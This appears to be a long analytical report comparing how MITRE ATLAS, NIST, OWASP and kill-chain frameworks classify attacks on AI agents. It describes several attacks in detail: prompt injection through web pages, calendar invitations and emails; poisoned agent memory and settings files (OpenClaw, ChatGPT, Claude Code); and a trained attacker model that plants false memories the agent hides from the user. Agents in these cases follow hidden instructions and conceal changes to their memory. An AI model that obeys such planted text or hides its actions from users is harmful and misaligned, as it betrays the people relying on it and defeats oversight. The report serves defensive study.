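- Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, used a web page to gain lasting remote control of the agent.

MITRE mentions no lasting change in its summary of the exposed panels, but persistence is central to the HiddenLayer attack. MITRE divides that attack into 18 steps, condensed here to ten.

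| Event | ATLAS tactic | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find configuration files in OpenClaw's public code | Reconnaissance | 1 |
| They identify the markers that separate messages, tool results and reasoning | Discovery | 10 |
| They write two injections and a script, and put them on a website | Resource Development | 2 |
| The victim takes the site's address for an official OpenClaw one | Defense Evasion | 8 |
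| The victim asks for a summary, and OpenClaw fetches the page | Initial Access | 3 |
| The model follows the hidden instructions and runs the script | Execution | 5 |
| The script adds instructions to a settings file | Persistence | 6 |
| Every new chat thread begins with those instructions | Persistence | 6 |
| OpenClaw fetches commands from the researchers' server and runs them | Command and Control | 14 |
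| The victim can no longer trust the agent | Impact | 16 |

The settings file, HEARTBEAT.md, is meant for tasks the user wants the agent to check regularly. OpenClaw adds its contents to the model's standing instructions. The researchers' addition looked like a note from the user about a personal to-do list. Whenever the user said hello, the agent was to fetch the latest tasks from the researchers' server, carry them out, and report only that it had completed them.

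From Initial Access onwards, the tactics follow the order of the columns because each step depended on an earlier one. The script had to run before it could edit the settings file, and the file had to be edited before a new chat would fetch the attackers' commands. A defender who noticed the agent visiting an unfamiliar to-do list could correctly trace the attack back to the settings file and then to the web page, as Hutchins and colleagues recommend.

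In this attack, Discovery came before Initial Access. MITRE describes Discovery as a way for attackers to look around an environment, often after compromising it, but here the victim had not yet visited the page. OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can study a copy and expect the victim's agent to use the same markers. A company that watches its own systems for signs of Discovery would not detect this step.

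### A change made before any access

A poisoned dataset is harder to fit into a fixed order of tactics. Suppose an attacker publishes a collection of labelled emails for training spam filters, with every message that mentions a certain company marked as harmless. Eight months later, a firm the attacker has never heard of downloads the collection and trains its filter on it. The filter now lets that company's spam through, and continues to do so after a restart.

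The attacker did all the work before having access to any victim's system. MITRE's labels restore the usual order of tactics by dividing the attack into three events. Publishing the dataset is Resource Development, its arrival through the supply chain is Initial Access, and its use in training is Persistence, as Training Data Poisoning. This division is consistent, and the filter's weights couldn't change before the firm trained it. But the attacker carried out only the first event, and the firm's own staff carried out the other two in the course of their normal work.

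The case therefore conflicts more with the idea of *keeping* a foothold than with the sequence, because the spammer had no foothold to keep when making the lasting change.

Lockheed Martin's chain can cover part of this attack, with the poisoned data as the weapon, the download as delivery and training as installation. The command-and-control phase doesn't apply, because the filter lets the spam through without further orders. Working backwards is also less useful, because an analyst who assumes that a break-in came before the poisoning could spend weeks searching the firm's logs for an intruder, when the relevant record is an employee's download. The same problem arises with published models that an attacker has altered.

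### Entry and persistence in one message

Sometimes a single act serves both goals. Schneier and colleagues analyse an attack that began with a calendar invitation and targeted Google Assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini model. The invitation's title contained instructions to open a Zoom link, but only after the user typed something like "thank you". When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant retrieved the invitation and read the title. After the user's next polite reply, the assistant opened Zoom, which streamed video of the user to the attacker.

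The attacker sent one invitation and didn't have to do anything else to make it last, because calendars keep their entries. Schneier and colleagues count the invitation as both initial access and retrieval-dependent persistence. Their definitions suggest that the storage came first, because initial access is complete only when the malicious text enters the model's context, and the invitation was already in the calendar by then.

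MITRE allows for this kind of overlap by linking Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application to both Initial Access and Persistence. Its case studies, however, assign only one tactic to each step. In one of them, researchers email a malicious prompt to an inbox that an AI agent manages. MITRE labels that step only as Initial Access, although the email could remain in the inbox for the agent to read again. Counting tactics across the case studies would therefore undercount persistence and make the attacks look more orderly than they were.

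Because entry and persistence overlap, a filter that rejects the invitation prevents both. But if the filter misses it, the attacker does not have to risk detection later by installing something.

### The chain as a planning aid

A defender of kill chains could reply that none of these cases matters much, because a chain is a way to plan defences, not a rule that attackers must follow. This view has good support. Hutchins and colleagues use their phases as the rows of a planning grid, with columns for detecting, denying, disrupting, degrading, deceiving or destroying an attack. An empty cell shows where a company may need to invest. Schneier and colleagues call their chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". *Adversary Models*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, teaches students to use the kill chain for the overall course of an attack and ATT&CK to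 label the techniques within it. MITRE also calls the two schemes complementary.

The reply holds for the planning grid, which is useful even if some attacks skip a row. It doesn't support the stronger claims that one mitigation stops an attack and that a late detection proves every earlier phase succeeded. Those claims hold only where each step depends on the one before, as most of the later steps did in the HiddenLayer attack. No defence against persistence would have affected the Freysa thief.

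The two chains also lead to different priorities for defenders. Hutchins and colleagues want them to detect attacks in earlier phases, ideally before the attacker gets in. Schneier and colleagues tell them to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and to limit what can follow, including persistence. This second approach is more realistic for language models, since no filter reliably separates instructions from data. It doesn't help much with the poisoned dataset, where the firm has to check the data before training.

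Defenders can also plan around the steps that many attacks share, wherever in the attack those steps come. MITRE drew the four OpenClaw incidents as a graph of attack paths to look for the chokepoints that Sundar describes. Among the most common techniques were prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Four incidents are a small sample, but the configuration changes show why it can matter more that attacks share a step than where the step comes. These changes let the attackers keep control in the HiddenLayer attack and helped the attacker escape the sandbox in the one-click attack. If OpenClaw had required the user's approval outside the chat for any change to its settings, the same check could have interrupted the first attack at Persistence and the second on the way to Privilege Escalation.

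## How do NIST's lifecycle stages and OWASP's risk lists sort attacks?

MITRE's tactics describe the purpose of an attacker's action but have no category for when in a model's life it happens. The attacker who mislabelled emails about one company, for example, did so months before any firm trained a spam filter on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this timing as one of its main categories, as does one of the AI security guides from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance for software developers, is better known for its "Top 10" lists, which rank risks and aren't organised by goal or timing.

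### NIST's five axes

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI along five axes. The March 2025 edition is the latest, and NIST intends to revise it as attacks develop.

- **Type of system.** Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- **Lifecycle stage.** This is the stage at which the attacker mounts the attack, mainly training or deployment.
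- **Goal.** The attacker wants to violate some property of the system: its availability to users, the integrity of its results, or the privacy of its data and design. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, where someone gets around the developer's restrictions.
- **Capabilities.** An attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, its inputs or its source code, or may only be able to send it queries.
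- **Knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack almost nothing, and in a gray-box attack something in between.

On these axes, the mislabelled emails are a training-time attack on a predictive system. The goal is an integrity violation, because the filter keeps working but gives the attacker's answer for one kind of message. The attacker controls some training data, including its labels, and needs to know almost nothing about the filter. NIST calls the method label flipping. Ruining a filter for everyone may require mislabelling a large share of the training data, according to Vassilev and colleagues, while a handful of mislabelled examples can change its answer on a few chosen messages. Targeting emails that mention one company falls between these extremes, and the number of false labels needed grows with the number of such emails.

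Putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a road-sign classifier is a deployment-time attack. Researchers have done this with a few black and white stickers, and other altered images have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. NIST calls this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example, though a person still sees a stop sign. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would classify the next clean sign correctly. The stickers may stay up for weeks and fool every passing car that uses the same model, but removing them ends the attack. Correcting the labels in the email collection, by contrast, would not fix a filter that a firm had already trained on them.

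NIST classifies attacks by the stage when the attacker acts, which may be long before the harm occurs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attack on availability can begin in training or deployment, although users typically feel the effects in deployment. Backdoor attacks usually span both stages, because the attacker has to plant a pattern in the training data and later present the same pattern to the finished model.

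The capability axis separates attacks that fall in the same lifecycle stage. Whoever flooded VirusTotal with mutated ransomware could also have poisoned a detector's training data, but had no control over the labels, which antivirus products assigned. NIST calls poisoning without control of the labels "clean-label poisoning," and Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware files submitted to threat-intelligence sites. A defender who checked only for wrong labels would miss this attack, because the problem is in the files themselves.

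Although NIST describes attacks by lifecycle stage, it arranges its index of attacks by the property violated. Prompt injection appears under all four violations for generative AI, with the same code number each time. Model poisoning has three different code numbers, one each under availability, integrity and "Supply Chain Attacks". The last heading fits oddly with the others, because a supply chain is a route into a system, not a property that an attacker can violate. On the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST has noted an error on the index's first page, which it plans to correct in a later revision. The code numbers are worth checking before citing them.

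NIST doesn't list persistence among attackers' goals. The goals it lists are kinds of harm to the victim's system, and persistence is usually a step towards harm. For example, an attacker might keep a foothold for a year and violate the victim's privacy only on the last day. NIST also leaves attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to conventional taxonomies, much as ATLAS leaves run keys to ATT&CK. It covers the security of agents in less than a page.

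### What a stage label is good for

A stage label shows what the attacker had to reach. The attacker who poisoned the spam filter had to get examples into its training data, while the one who fooled the car only had to put something in front of its camera.

It also shows which team had a chance to stop them. The people who collect the firm's training data could have checked where the emails came from, but the people who run the finished filter would see only ordinary messages arriving. In the stop sign case, even careful inspection of the training data would find nothing, because nothing was wrong with it.

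A defender who has the chance to stop an attack may still fail. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that tests each training example and excludes it if it makes the model less accurate. This works best against poisoning that damages the whole model. Mislabelled emails about one company might hardly change the filter's overall accuracy, so the method could miss them, and they call this kind of targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. Vassilev and colleagues recommend controlling access to training data and recording its origin, neither of which requires recognising a bad example.

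The best defence may also belong to a different stage from the attack. Attackers use adversarial images against deployed models, but one of the more successful defences is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered images and trains the model on them with the correct labels. This usually reduces the model's accuracy on normal images. A security manager who sends every deployment-time attack to the operations team would miss this defence.

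Stages are hardest to apply when a model keeps learning in service. Some industrial plants use a model to detect attacks on their equipment, and operators often retrain it on data from the running plant because sensor readings drift as the plant ages. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operators collect that data, so the retrained detector treats those signals as normal and misses a real attack later. The attacker acts while the system is in service, yet Vassilev and colleagues class this as poisoning, which they define as an attack on the training stage. To assign a stage, an analyst therefore has to know how the victim uses the data as well as when the attacker acted. The same difficulty arises when developers train chatbots on users' ratings.

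### OWASP's AI Exchange

OWASP's *AI Exchange*, an online guide to AI security, also divides threats by when they occur, but into three groups instead of two. Development-time threats are attacks on the development environment and supply chain. Input threats are attacks made through the input to a running model. The third group covers other attacks on the running system.

OWASP splits runtime in two so that it can concentrate on what is specific to AI. Its *4. Runtime conventional security threats* points out that an AI system is also an ordinary IT system, so an attacker can break into its user database. Plenty of existing guidance covers such attacks. OWASP also treats most development-time attacks, such as breaking into a training database, as conventional, but with consequences that can be specific to AI, such as a change in the model's behaviour.

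This split can separate attacks that MITRE puts together. Suppose one attacker edits an agent's settings file after logging in with a stolen password, and another gets the agent to make the same edit through hidden text on a web page. By OWASP's definitions, the first is a conventional runtime threat and the second is an input threat. ATLAS classifies both edits as Modify AI Agent Configuration, a technique under Persistence. OWASP's groups would help a defender close the route the attacker used, and MITRE's technique would help them find the altered file.

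OWASP acknowledges that its categories overlap. According to OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, training data usually exists only during development, but continuous training brings some of it into the live environment, where it also needs protection. A later version of the same guide lists attacks on an agent's stored plans under development-time threats, but adds that plans stored at runtime also fall under a separate control for the integrity of augmentation data. Without that note, a team that protects the plan templates it ships could forget the plans the agent saves while working.

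### What a Top 10 entry describes

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications is a list of ten entries, with no stages or tactics. OWASP published the third version in August 2026, and SC Media gives its entries in order. The right-hand column below classifies each entry by what its name refers to.

| Rank | Entry | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A method of attack |
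| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A harmful outcome |
| 3 | Excessive agency | A design fault |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | A route into the system |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | A method of attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A missing limit, and the resulting cost |
| 7 | Misinformation | A harmful outcome |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A harmful outcome |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in one component, the search index |
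| 10 | Improper output handling | A design fault |

Each entry is a risk that OWASP's contributors think developers should worry about. Some of these risks can arise without an attacker, and those cases don't fit in a catalogue of attacker goals. For example, a model can produce misinformation because it hallucinates, and an agent with excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires) can delete the wrong files after an ambiguous request.

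OWASP (2026) set the order of its 2026 list by weighing its experts' views against thousands of real incidents. The two sources disagreed most strikingly about the top entry, prompt injection, which would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts overrated the danger. The evidence for the third entry, excessive agency, looks firmer. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on that risk.

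A high rank is therefore a reason to spend money on a risk, but a poor guide to how often or when in an attack it occurs. Persistence has no entry of its own, although several entries, such as data and model poisoning, can involve it.

The ranks also change. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth and misinformation from ninth to seventh. OWASP numbers entries by rank, so a number without a year is ambiguous. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE cites "LLM10:2025" for unbounded consumption. Days later OWASP published its 2026 list, with improper output handling in tenth place.

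### Why one incident matches several entries

OWASP wrote separate lists for AI agents. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, first published in February 2025, lists 15 threats for people modelling what could go wrong in a system. The first is memory poisoning, and others include tool misuse and attacks on communication between agents. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released the shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries labelled ASI01 to ASI10 and input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

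The lists overlap heavily. Memory poisoning in the February list corresponds to ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, which also covers poisoned retrieval stores, as Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains. The LLM list also covers those stores, under vector and embedding weaknesses. In ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, an attacker manipulates an agent's text input to change its goal, which is often prompt injection named for its result.

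OWASP publishes mappings to help readers move between the lists. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 outside frameworks, including ATLAS. Claw Times reports that OWASP also reviewed eight incidents from January to 11 April 2026 and mapped each to both the LLM list and the agentic list. In one, attackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help them break into Mexican government agencies, so the lists can also cover attacks in which AI is the tool rather than the target.

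MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how the overlap arises. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes the attack. A developer copies a software project from the internet and asks the agent for help. The agent notices that some packages are missing and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. A malicious payload then spreads from the project to the agent's memory and its global hooks, scripts that can run in every session. Through the memory, it also reaches the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as highly trustworthy. The effects persist across new sessions, other projects and reboots.

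The article's author, who works at Cisco and co-leads the ASI06 entry, places the flaw under ASI06. That is reasonable, though hardly an independent opinion. Other entries fit too:

- The malicious package came through the software supply chain, which has an entry in both Top 10 lists.
- The text in memory works as a prompt injection, first on the LLM list. The author calls the attack persistent prompt injection.
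- If the text changes what the agent tries to do, that is Agent Goal Hijack.

These labels can all apply to the same incident because they describe different parts of it: how the payload arrived, how it works, where it stays and what it does to the agent. Someone who counts incidents by entry must either count MemoryTrap several times or choose one part as the most important. A developer who wants to prevent a repeat can use all the labels, since each suggests a different defence.

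### Lifecycle phases in ATLAS

MITRE also uses stages, but attaches them to defences. In the data file, each mitigation has a list of "lifecycle-phases" drawn from six: Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. Techniques have tactics instead of phases. Their platforms field, with values such as Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI, resembles NIST's axis for the type of system.

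The phases show when a defender can act. MITRE lists Sanitize Training Data under the two data phases and also under Monitoring and Maintenance, because a model that keeps learning needs repeated checks. This is a sensible way to handle the industrial detector, which was hard to place by stage. Memory Hardening, which includes access controls on an agent's memory and a history of known good versions, applies in AI Model Engineering, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. Human approval of an agent's actions applies only in Deployment.

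Working out a technique's stage from the phases of the mitigations against it would give wrong answers. MITRE assigns Predictive AI Model Hardening, which includes adversarial training, to Data Preparation and AI Model Engineering, so this method would classify the stickers on the stop sign as a training-time attack. User Training and AI Red Team (authorised testing by simulated attackers) would not identify a stage, because MITRE assigns them to all six phases.

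### A record with four fields

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists as valuable viewpoints that each cover only part of the problem, and offers a larger framework. To compare how different schemes classify one attack, it is enough to know when someone writes the change, what carries it, when it takes effect and what it is for.

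| Attack | When written | Carrier | When it takes effect | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled emails | Before training | Training data, then the filter's weights | When that company's spam arrives | Getting the spam through |
| Stickers on a stop sign | During deployment | The sign itself | When a car's camera sees the sign | Making the car misread it |
| Imitated sensor signals | During operation, before retraining | Plant data, then the detector's weights | When a real attack follows the retraining | Hiding that attack |
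| MemoryTrap | During deployment, at installation | Memory entry and hooks | In later sessions | Steering the agent |

The stop sign differs from the other three because its carrier is outside the victim's system. The attack can repeat as long as the stickers stay up, even though the attacker has changed nothing that the car's owner runs. The first column matters in the industrial example because "training-time" alone could wrongly suggest that the attacker must have acted before the detector went into service.

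An attack with several carriers may need several rows. MemoryTrap should have one for the memory entry and another for the hooks, because they can have different effects and a defender has to remove them separately. Cisco describes a fix in which Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt, but this addressed only the memory entry's route to that prompt.

The schemes differ in which of these fields they use:

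| Scheme | Field it sorts by |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques | What it is for, as the attacker's immediate goal |
| NIST's stages | When written, or when the data enters training |
| NIST's index | What it is for, mostly as the property violated |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | When written, with runtime split by route |
| OWASP's Top 10 lists | No single field |
| ATLAS mitigations | None of the four, since the phases concern the defender |

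MITRE and NIST can record an attack's purpose differently without either being wrong. MITRE classes the mislabelled emails as persistence because the change stays in the model, while NIST classes them as an integrity violation because the filter gives false results. The fourth field, purpose, is also the hardest to fill in, because an investigator can find the stored change but has to infer what the attacker wanted it for, and probably can't ask them.

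None of the schemes sorts attacks mainly by when they take effect. Schneier and colleagues come closest by distinguishing retrieval-dependent from retrieval-independent persistence. Yet a victim usually notices the effect first, and the time between the attacker's write and its effect determines how far back a defender must go for a clean copy. If the company's first spam arrives six months after the firm trained its filter, a backup from last month will contain the same poisoned weights.

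## Where does poisoned agent memory belong?

Poisoned memory fits MITRE's Persistence tactic better than most attacks on AI systems do, because a planted entry restores the attacker's change after a session ends. OWASP treats it as a separate risk. NIST's lifecycle axis groups it with other attacks on deployed models, including those that leave no lasting change. There is a good argument for each placement, but each omits something a defender may need to know.

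### How a stranger's text becomes a trusted note

Suppose a bookkeeper's AI assistant checks her inbox and finds a stranger's email containing a hidden instruction to note that one of her suppliers has changed its bank account. The assistant saves the note and gives her an ordinary summary of the morning's messages. Two weeks later, in a new session that includes the note but not the email, she asks where to send the supplier's payment, and the assistant gives her the stranger's account number.

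The text gained trust when the assistant saved it. The model or the bookkeeper could have doubted the email's sender, but the saved note looks like everything else the assistant has learned about her work. MITRE points out in ATLAS that users control memory through normal conversation, such as by asking an assistant to remember a preference, and that an attacker can make the same request through prompt injection.

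MITRE describes the result as lasting changes "to the LLM", which is slightly misleading because the model's weights stay the same. If the operator switches models but keeps the stored notes, the new model will read the false note too.

### From false facts to spying

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave it a memory. His post *ChatGPT*, on the blog Embrace The Red, covers three routes into that memory: connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. MITRE's case study describes the first route. Rehberger hid a prompt in the header of a Google Doc, in tiny letters the same colour as the page, and shared the document with the victim. When the victim referred to something in the document, ChatGPT saved a list of false facts. The chat window showed that ChatGPT had updated its memory, but nobody had approved the change.

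Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a second demonstration, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction to display an image from the attacker's server with every reply and to put the user's data in the image's web address. The image could be invisible. Every new chat loaded the instruction, so the attacker received whatever the user typed from then on, along with ChatGPT's answers.

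OpenAI's September 2024 fix for the macOS app only stopped the app from leaking data through images. Rehberger noted that a website could still plant memories.

The fix therefore ended the attacker's access to the conversations, but the attacker could still influence the answers. Both versions of the attack count as Memory (T0080.000), a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning under Persistence. An investigator can't tell from the ATLAS label alone whether somebody is still receiving the victim's messages.

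OpenAI's first decision is understandable, since a false fact in memory gives an outsider no access to anything. But the spyware used the same unapproved write to memory, which OpenAI left possible. Other researchers have since used it in new attacks. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how prompts in the comment sections of news sites and blogs planted memories and leaked the user's existing ones. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file planted an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering any question.

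### How often companies try it

Rehberger, Tenable and Radware demonstrated what an attacker could do. The best evidence of use outside research comes from Microsoft (2026) and concerns advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these prompts also contained instructions to save information to the assistant's memory. One financial blog used its prompt to tell the assistant to remember the blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

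Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package that adds the buttons to a website.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. It notes that the results varied between assistants and over time. The counts may also be too low. Microsoft's suggested searches look for words like "remember" and "trusted", so if its researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts without them.

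This probably explains why MITRE still labelled Memory as Demonstrated, not Realized, in July 2026. Realized requires a threat actor and a real incident, but Microsoft describes the companies as legitimate businesses and doesn't confirm a victim.

### How often it can work

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success under conditions that are hard for the attacker. The attacker sends a single email, can't query the victim's agent beforehand and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, doesn't reveal this in its reply, and behaves differently in a later session as a result.

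Each test case has an inbox with one malicious email among harmless ones, a false memory to plant, and a question to ask in a separate session. The agent fetches the messages from a real mail server. The cases cover false facts and false preferences, and the possible harms range from financial loss to bad health advice.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, MemGhost, to write the emails, using a simulated agent whose memory and replies they could inspect. Each practice email received a reward of I × (S + λ), where I scores how well the agent adopted the false memory, S scores how well its reply hid this, and λ is a small positive number. An email that changed nothing in memory received zero, whatever its S score. Early in training, the simulated agent often announced the new memory, which reduced S to zero. Without λ, those emails would also have received zero, and the reward would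 not have distinguished them from emails that changed nothing in memory.

They used 52 cases for training and tested MemGhost on the other 56. In the table, "background" means the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, and "foreground" means the user asked it to. All figures are percentages.

| Agent and model | Mode | Saved | Hidden | Later effect | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
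| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 |

Simple commands did much worse against these two models. An email that just told the agent to silently save the memory never succeeded against either, although it worked in 78.6 per cent of background tests on a cheaper model, Grok 4.1 Fast. A defender who tests an agent only with obvious injections could wrongly conclude that its memory is safe.

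The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried didn't reliably stop MemGhost. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed about 92 per cent of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed about 93 per cent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on the Claude Code SDK.

Asking the agent to list what it had checked and done was more effective at exposing the attack. Complete success on OpenClaw fell from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent, because the agent's account usually revealed the attack. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9 per cent of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2 per cent. A user who reads the account still has to find and delete the entry.

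The success rates cover only false memories that were already known to work once planted. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases, placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw, and kept only the 108 in which it produced the intended behaviour. An arbitrary false memory would probably do worse. The rates also cover only one later session, so they don't measure how long a planted entry remains effective.

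### Poisoned memory without prompt injection

Cisco explains that the payload in MemoryTrap, the Claude Code flaw, was an installation script, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the model to save anything. JavaScript packages can run such scripts automatically, and this one ran after the user let Claude Code install the project's packages.

The script made three changes:

- It overwrote the memory file of every project on the computer. The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt.
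- It changed Claude Code's global settings so that a hook added the attacker's text to the context before every prompt.
- It added a line to the settings of the user's command shell, the program that runs typed commands. The line switched automatic memory back on each time the user started Claude, even if they had turned it off.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. The researchers then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep an API key, a password that programs use. The agent recommended writing it into a source file that would be saved in the project's shared history, and gave no warning. Cisco reports no success rates, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

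An analyst using ATLAS would record the overwritten memory files as Memory and the changed hook as Modify AI Agent Configuration. The shell setting works much like a run key and belongs with ATT&CK's conventional persistence techniques. The Memory label doesn't quite fit, because MITRE describes attackers planting memories through direct or indirect prompt injection. This attacker used an ordinary script, which even a perfect prompt injection filter wouldn't have stopped.

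Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user of the machine fully trusted, and that scripts running as that user may change settings and memories. It also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. On this view, MemoryTrap is a malicious package, and the memory file is only one of many things it could have altered. This is fair, because code with the user's permissions could also have stolen the API key directly. But a poisoned memory file contains only text, so a scanner that looks for malicious programs may not flag it after the script has finished. Anthropic did remove user memories from the system prompt, which suggests it saw some value in limiting the authority of that text.

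### One promotional button in eight schemes

Microsoft's case is a good test of the schemes because it is simple. Suppose a freelancer clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on an invoicing company's blog. The prompt also tells her assistant to remember the company as the best choice for freelancers. The assistant saves this, and a month later she asks it which invoicing software to buy. The four-field record is:

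- **When written:** during deployment, when she clicks the button.
- **Carrier:** a memory entry.
- **When it takes effect:** in a later session, when she asks about invoicing.
- **What it is for:** getting the company recommended.

Microsoft assigned the ATT&CK and ATLAS labels below. The others follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Placement |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Execution, as User Execution: Malicious Link |
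| ATLAS | Execution for the injected prompt, Persistence for the memory entry |
| Lockheed Martin's kill chain | Installation, when the assistant saves the entry |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial access, then persistence |
| NIST | Deployment stage, most naturally an integrity violation |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Input threat |
| OWASP's LLM Top 10 | Prompt injection |
| OWASP's agentic lists | Memory Poisoning in February 2025, ASI06 since December 2025 |

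The ATT&CK row records only the click, so an analyst who read only that row might conclude that the incident ended when the freelancer closed the page.

The prompt injection is also hard to classify. The company wrote the prompt, but it reaches the assistant as the freelancer's own message, so it has features of both direct and indirect injection. Microsoft lists only the general technique and doesn't choose between the two. The difference matters for defence because one of Microsoft's safeguards separates the user's instructions from outside content, and here the outside content arrives in the place reserved for the user's instructions.

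MITRE's placement of poisoned memory under Persistence has the same weakness here as with the false wiki page, because the invoicing company gains lasting influence but no access. The argument for Persistence is that the entry outlasts the session, and that the same kind of entry gave Rehberger continuing access to a user's chats. Defenders can also tell from the label that they should look for something stored, which is the right response in both cases.

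### What the deployment stage hides

According to Cisco, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI includes direct and indirect prompt injection, and these are the closest matches for most memory poisoning. The poisoned memory is written and takes effect while the model is in service, so "deployment" is the correct stage. An injection that makes an assistant forward one invoice and leaves nothing behind also belongs to that stage. A security team that records both incidents as "deployment-time prompt injection" may close both by blocking the sender and ending the session. That is enough for the invoice incident, but it leaves a planted memory in place.

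NIST's stage is still useful to the defender because it indicates that the attacker didn't touch the training data or the weights. The team that runs the agent can therefore handle the problem without retraining the model or asking its developer for a clean copy. A label like "persistence" doesn't make this clear, because in ATLAS it also covers poisoned training data.

Classifying memory attacks by the property they violate separates them even further. Rehberger's false facts violate integrity, and his spyware violates privacy. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he planted a memory that stopped ChatGPT from working for the user in chat after chat, which violates availability. NIST would put these attacks under three headings, even though all three are stored in memory and the user removes them the same way. NIST's headings are useful for estimating the damage, but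 a single Persistence heading is better for finding the cause.

### Memory and retrieval

OWASP's agentic Top 10 puts poisoned memory in a broader category than ATLAS does. Palo Alto Networks summarises that category, ASI06, as the poisoning of "RAG stores, memory, or context windows". ATLAS splits the same attacks between RAG Poisoning and the Memory and Thread sub-techniques of Context Poisoning.

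| | Memory entry | Indexed document | Chat thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stores the text | The agent, or code that edits its files | The system's normal indexing | The chat application |
| Whom it usually affects | One user | Anyone whose question matches | Everyone in the thread |
| When the model reads it again | Every session, or when a search finds it | When a search finds it | With each new message |
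| ATLAS | Memory (T0080.000) | RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Thread (T0080.001) |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | ASI06 | ASI06 | ASI06 |

The case for one broad entry is that memory files, document indexes and chat histories all have the same weakness. The co-lead of ASI06, writing for OWASP, says the entry is about an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. For each of the three, a developer can ask who can write to it and whether the model treats its contents as trustworthy.

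The technical line between memory and retrieval is also blurring. Some agents keep their memories in a searchable database and load only those that seem relevant to the user's request. Zhang and colleagues tested one such system, Mem0, with the agents' usual memory files switched off, and MemGhost still succeeded completely in 85.7 per cent of background tests on OpenClaw. This would count as Memory in ATLAS, but the agent retrieves the false entry through a search, as it would a poisoned document.

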